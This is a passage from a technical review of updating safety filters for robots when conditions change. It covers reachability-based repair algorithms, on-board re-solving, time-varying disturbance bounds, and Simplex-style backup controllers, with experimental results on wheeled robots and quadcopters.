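In the grid example, a tailwind increases the smallest safe distance at speed 4 from 7 cells to 10. Successive steps give 5, 8 and 10 cells when starting from h, and 8, 9 and 10 when starting from the old boundary (a warm start). The warm start takes the same number of steps here, but its intermediate safe regions include fewer unsafe states.

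The effect on computing time also varies. In tests with two state variables, a warm start reduced the time from 21.4 to 7.7 seconds after the disturbance bound grew, but increased it from 6.0 to 11.7 seconds after the bound shrank. For a ten-variable quadcopter model, split into three smaller problems, a warm start cut the update time for a heavier load and stronger wind from 3.7 to 2.8 hours, which is still far too long to wait in flight.

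*Refining Almost-Safe Value Functions on the Fly*, by Tonkens and colleagues, presents two algorithms that use warm starts in the control loop. Both can start from any function, including a neural network that classifies some unsafe states as safe.

RefineCBF updates every cell of the grid with the usual recursion. If the conditions stop changing and the iteration converges, the safe set is control-invariant and contains no failure states. Before then, though, the safe set can temporarily expand into unsafe states. A more careful version first lets values only decrease until they stop changing, then lets the safe set grow again.

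HJ-Patch only ever lowers values, and it updates only an active set of cells:

1. Put all cells whose value is close to zero into the active set.
2. Lower the value of every active cell from which even the best control would let the value fall.
3. Remove the cells whose values did not change, and add the neighbours of those whose values did, as long as they are near the boundary.
4. Repeat until the active set is empty.

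If a new obstacle appears, HJ-Patch lowers the affected values to the new margin and activates the cells around the new boundary. If the brakes weaken or the wind grows, it activates the whole boundary. It converges to the largest control-invariant set inside the original safe set, up to grid errors. While conditions stay fixed, the set of false-safe states never grows from one iteration to the next. But the safe set can't grow either, so when the tailwind in the grid example stops, HJ-Patch leaves the boundary at speed 4 at 10 cells, while RefineCBF moves it back to 7.

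Tonkens and colleagues tested HJ-Patch and RefineCBF on a simulated Jackal, a small wheeled robot with four state variables that discovered obstacles with a short-range LiDAR. The safety filter ran at 50 Hz, but new value functions arrived only one to three times a second, so the filter used each one for 17 to 50 decisions. HJ-Patch avoided collisions in nine of ten runs on an ordinary processor. In the tenth, new values reached the filter late twice in a row, which may explain the collision. RefineCBF needed a graphics processor to run fast enough. Solving from scratch was too slow and led to collisions. Combining a separately computed boundary for each obstacle also led to collisions, because a manoeuvre that avoids one obstacle can lead into another.

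The experiments on real robots used only RefineCBF and its more careful version, with two to five updates a second. In each comparison, the baseline ran the same algorithm but did not receive the new information.

| Robot | Change during the run | Success with the new information | Success without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Jackal | A block falls into the robot's path | Consistent over 5 trials | Collided |
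| Quadcopter | An obstacle comes into view behind another | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Quadcopter | A fan blows across a narrow passage | 9 of 10 | 0 of 10 |

These tests left out much of the difficulty of sensing. A motion-capture system supplied the robots' positions, and the researchers simulated the obstacle and wind sensors. They had also measured the fan's disturbance bounds in advance for several fan speeds. A desktop computer did the calculations.

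The update rate limits the method more than one would expect from the success rates. Each update extends the analysis of the new conditions by only 0.1 s, so looking one second ahead takes ten updates, or 3 to 10 seconds at the simulation's rates. This was enough for small, slow robots, and the quadcopter's value function settled in under two seconds after the hidden obstacle appeared. A car travelling at 20 m/s takes 2.5 s to stop on a dry road. If it detected a new wall, it would need about 25 updates to look that far ahead, which would take more than eight seconds at 3 Hz.

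A formula with a few adjustable parameters is faster to update than a grid. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Real-time Safety Index Adaptation for Parameter-varying Systems via Determinant Gradient Ascend*, use such a formula for robots whose load or motor strength changes. They express the requirement that a safe command always exists as the condition that none of the determinants of a matrix is negative. After a change, the program adjusts the parameters in the direction that raises the lowest determinant until all of them meet the condition. Computing a formula from scratch can take more than ten minutes even for a simple vehicle, while each adjustment only requires evaluating an expression prepared in advance. They tested the method numerically on a two-joint arm.

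### Solving again on board

Weekly and Bayen's solver may make repairs unnecessary for small models, because it can recompute the whole value function between control steps. The table gives the solve time on a workstation GPU and on the Jetson AGX Thor, an onboard computer for robots.

| Problem | State variables | Points per axis | Workstation | Jetson AGX Thor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicle drifting in constant wind | 2 | 200 | 7 ms | 19 ms |
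| Vehicle drifting in uneven wind | 2 | 200 | 14 ms | 37 ms |
| Air3D | 3 | 51 | 9 ms | 29 ms |
| Air3D | 3 | 101 | 102 ms | 355 ms |
| Pursuit game | 4 | 31 | 16 ms | 54 ms |
| Pursuit game | 4 | 51 | 222 ms | Not reported |

These times use 32-bit arithmetic, which is faster than the usual 64-bit arithmetic. Both gave identical unsafe sets in two and three dimensions, and in four dimensions the 32-bit version changed at most 0.1% of the unsafe set's cells. Coarse grids cause larger errors. With 31 points across a 20 m area, a safety margin of one cell takes up 67 cm on every side of an obstacle.

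Weekly and Bayen have not tested the solver on a physical robot. Their closed-loop demonstration simulates six quadcopters fighting wildfires in shifting wind, and it concerns planning rather than collision avoidance. Ten times a second, the solver calculates which drone can reach each point of a 20 × 20 km region first, and a dispatcher sends that drone to the next fire. Each calculation took about 4 ms on the workstation and 10 ms on the Jetson. The drones put out all three fires, though the wind was known exactly. Weekly and Bayen leave testing the solver as a safety filter under changing disturbances to future work.

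All three approaches update the boundary faster than a conventional offline computation, but they have different limits.

| Approach | Time to a new boundary | Largest model tested online | Changes it can handle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Looking it up | One network evaluation | 9 state variables and 3 parameters, in simulation | Those included in training |
| Repairing it | Up to about 2 s in the hidden-obstacle test | 4 state variables | New obstacles, control limits or disturbance bounds |
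| Solving again | 7 to 222 ms on a workstation | 4 state variables | The same, if the robot can measure them |

Repairing the safe region or solving for it again requires a correct model of the dynamics and an up-to-date bound on the disturbance, but no one has to foresee a particular obstacle or wind speed.

### When the robot is already outside the new safe set

Even a perfect, instant update can come too late. If rain starts when the car is 45 m from the wall at 20 m/s, its value drops at once from +20 m to −5 m, and no controller can prevent the collision. Tonkens and colleagues likewise note that their repair algorithms reduce the number of false-safe states but do not protect a robot already in one.

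Updating is still worthwhile because it can reduce the damage or gain time. The car hits the wall more slowly if it brakes at once than if its filter starts braking only at the dry-road boundary. Borquez and colleagues simulated an Air3D evader whose maximum turn rate suddenly fell from 5 to 2.5 rad/s because of an engine fault, which put it inside the new unsafe set. With the updated value function, the evader began to avoid the pursuer immediately and narrowly escaped, but only because the engine recovered and restored its full turn rate. With the old value function, it continued towards its goal and collided.

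The filter also needs a rule for these states, because outside the safe set there may be no command that satisfies a control barrier function filter's inequality. Lin and colleagues allow violations of the inequality but penalise them heavily, so the optimisation always returns a command. Tonkens and colleagues suggest sending the robot towards the nearest state in the new safe set, but the robot may be unable to reach it without failing. Chen and colleagues leave the robot's behaviour during an update to future work.

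To rule out this situation, the robot must allow for the change before it happens. If the road can turn wet at any moment and the filter needs half a second to respond, the car must always keep enough distance from the wall to stop on a wet road, plus the 10 m it travels before the filter responds. It then drives as though the road were already wet, so updating gains it nothing. Updating lets the robot be less cautious only when conditions change gradually, or when it can detect a change in conditions ahead before reaching it.

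Tonkens, Yip and colleagues (2025) point out in *From Space to Time* that looking up the boundary for the current wind is unsafe if the wind keeps growing, because each stored boundary assumes that its disturbance bound will never change. Their method, Space2Time, assumes a known limit on how much the wind can differ between nearby places. For example, if the wind changes by at most 0.5 m/s per metre and the drone flies at up to 4 m/s, the wind it meets increases by at most 2 m/s each second.

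The value function then covers a disturbance bound that grows over time, starting from the measured wind. The method also requires a fallback region, such as open sky above a city, where the drone can stay safe even in the strongest wind. If the wind is now 3 m/s and could reach its maximum of 9 m/s in three seconds, a state counts as safe only when the drone can reach the fallback region within those three seconds without a collision. In simulations and flights with a quadcopter, Space2Time was substantially safer than existing methods without a large loss of performance. Its guarantee would not cover an abrupt change, such as when a robot moves onto an oily patch of floor.

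### What a backup controller has to assume

The fallback region is central to runtime assurance, which protects a system during operation from an unverified controller. The best-known runtime assurance design is the Simplex architecture. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) describes its three components: a high-performance controller without guarantees, a simpler high-assurance controller that can stabilise the system, and a decision module that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) recommends this design for learned controllers because realistic learned systems cannot yet be completely verified.

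The decision module lets the learned policy act only while the backup could still recover. It therefore needs S_π for the backup policy. This region is easier to certify than S_π for a large network, but it may be much smaller than S_best. For example, a backup that brakes gently has to take over farther from the wall than the best controller would.

Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, reduce this caution for a wheeled robot that follows a path. The region of attraction is the set of states from which a backup controller brings the robot back to stable tracking. Before deployment, they certify a core region in which neighbouring trajectories converge, then add states from which they prove by reachability analysis that the robot reaches the core. They repeat this for different ranges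 of operating conditions. At runtime, the decision module assembles the region for the current conditions.

They also use several backup controllers, since one may recover from states where another cannot. Switching between controllers can destabilise a robot even if each controller is stable on its own. Standard remedies are to require a minimum time between switches or to prove that a measure of the tracking error falls at every switch.

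In tests on a real robot, the system stayed safe with a controller trained to imitate demonstrations. A decision took 0.028 ms on average and 4.13 ms at worst, less than 10% of the control period. The analysis has only two state variables, the robot's sideways distance from the path and its heading error, which makes it possible to do the heavy computation in advance.

Any backup controller depends on assumptions of its own:

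- **It starts in time.** The switching point has to allow for the time that the decision module takes.
- **It does not share the fault.** *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) explains that redundant copies of learned components can fail together, which is why Simplex uses a different kind of controller as the backup. A faulty distance sensor can still mislead both controllers if both rely on it.
- **Its final state remains safe.** A parked car is safe from the wall but perhaps not from the traffic behind it.
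- **Its region matches the current conditions.** A region certified for a dry road contains states from which the backup cannot stop in time on a wet one.

A safe backup can also prevent the robot from finishing its task. In another simulation by Tonkens and colleagues, a quadcopter had to fly around an obstacle to reach its goal. One filter allowed an action only if the drone could afterwards stop and hover safely. The drone never collided, but it got stuck in front of the obstacle. With RefineCBF, which accounts for every available manoeuvre instead of one fixed backup, the drone flew over the obstacle.
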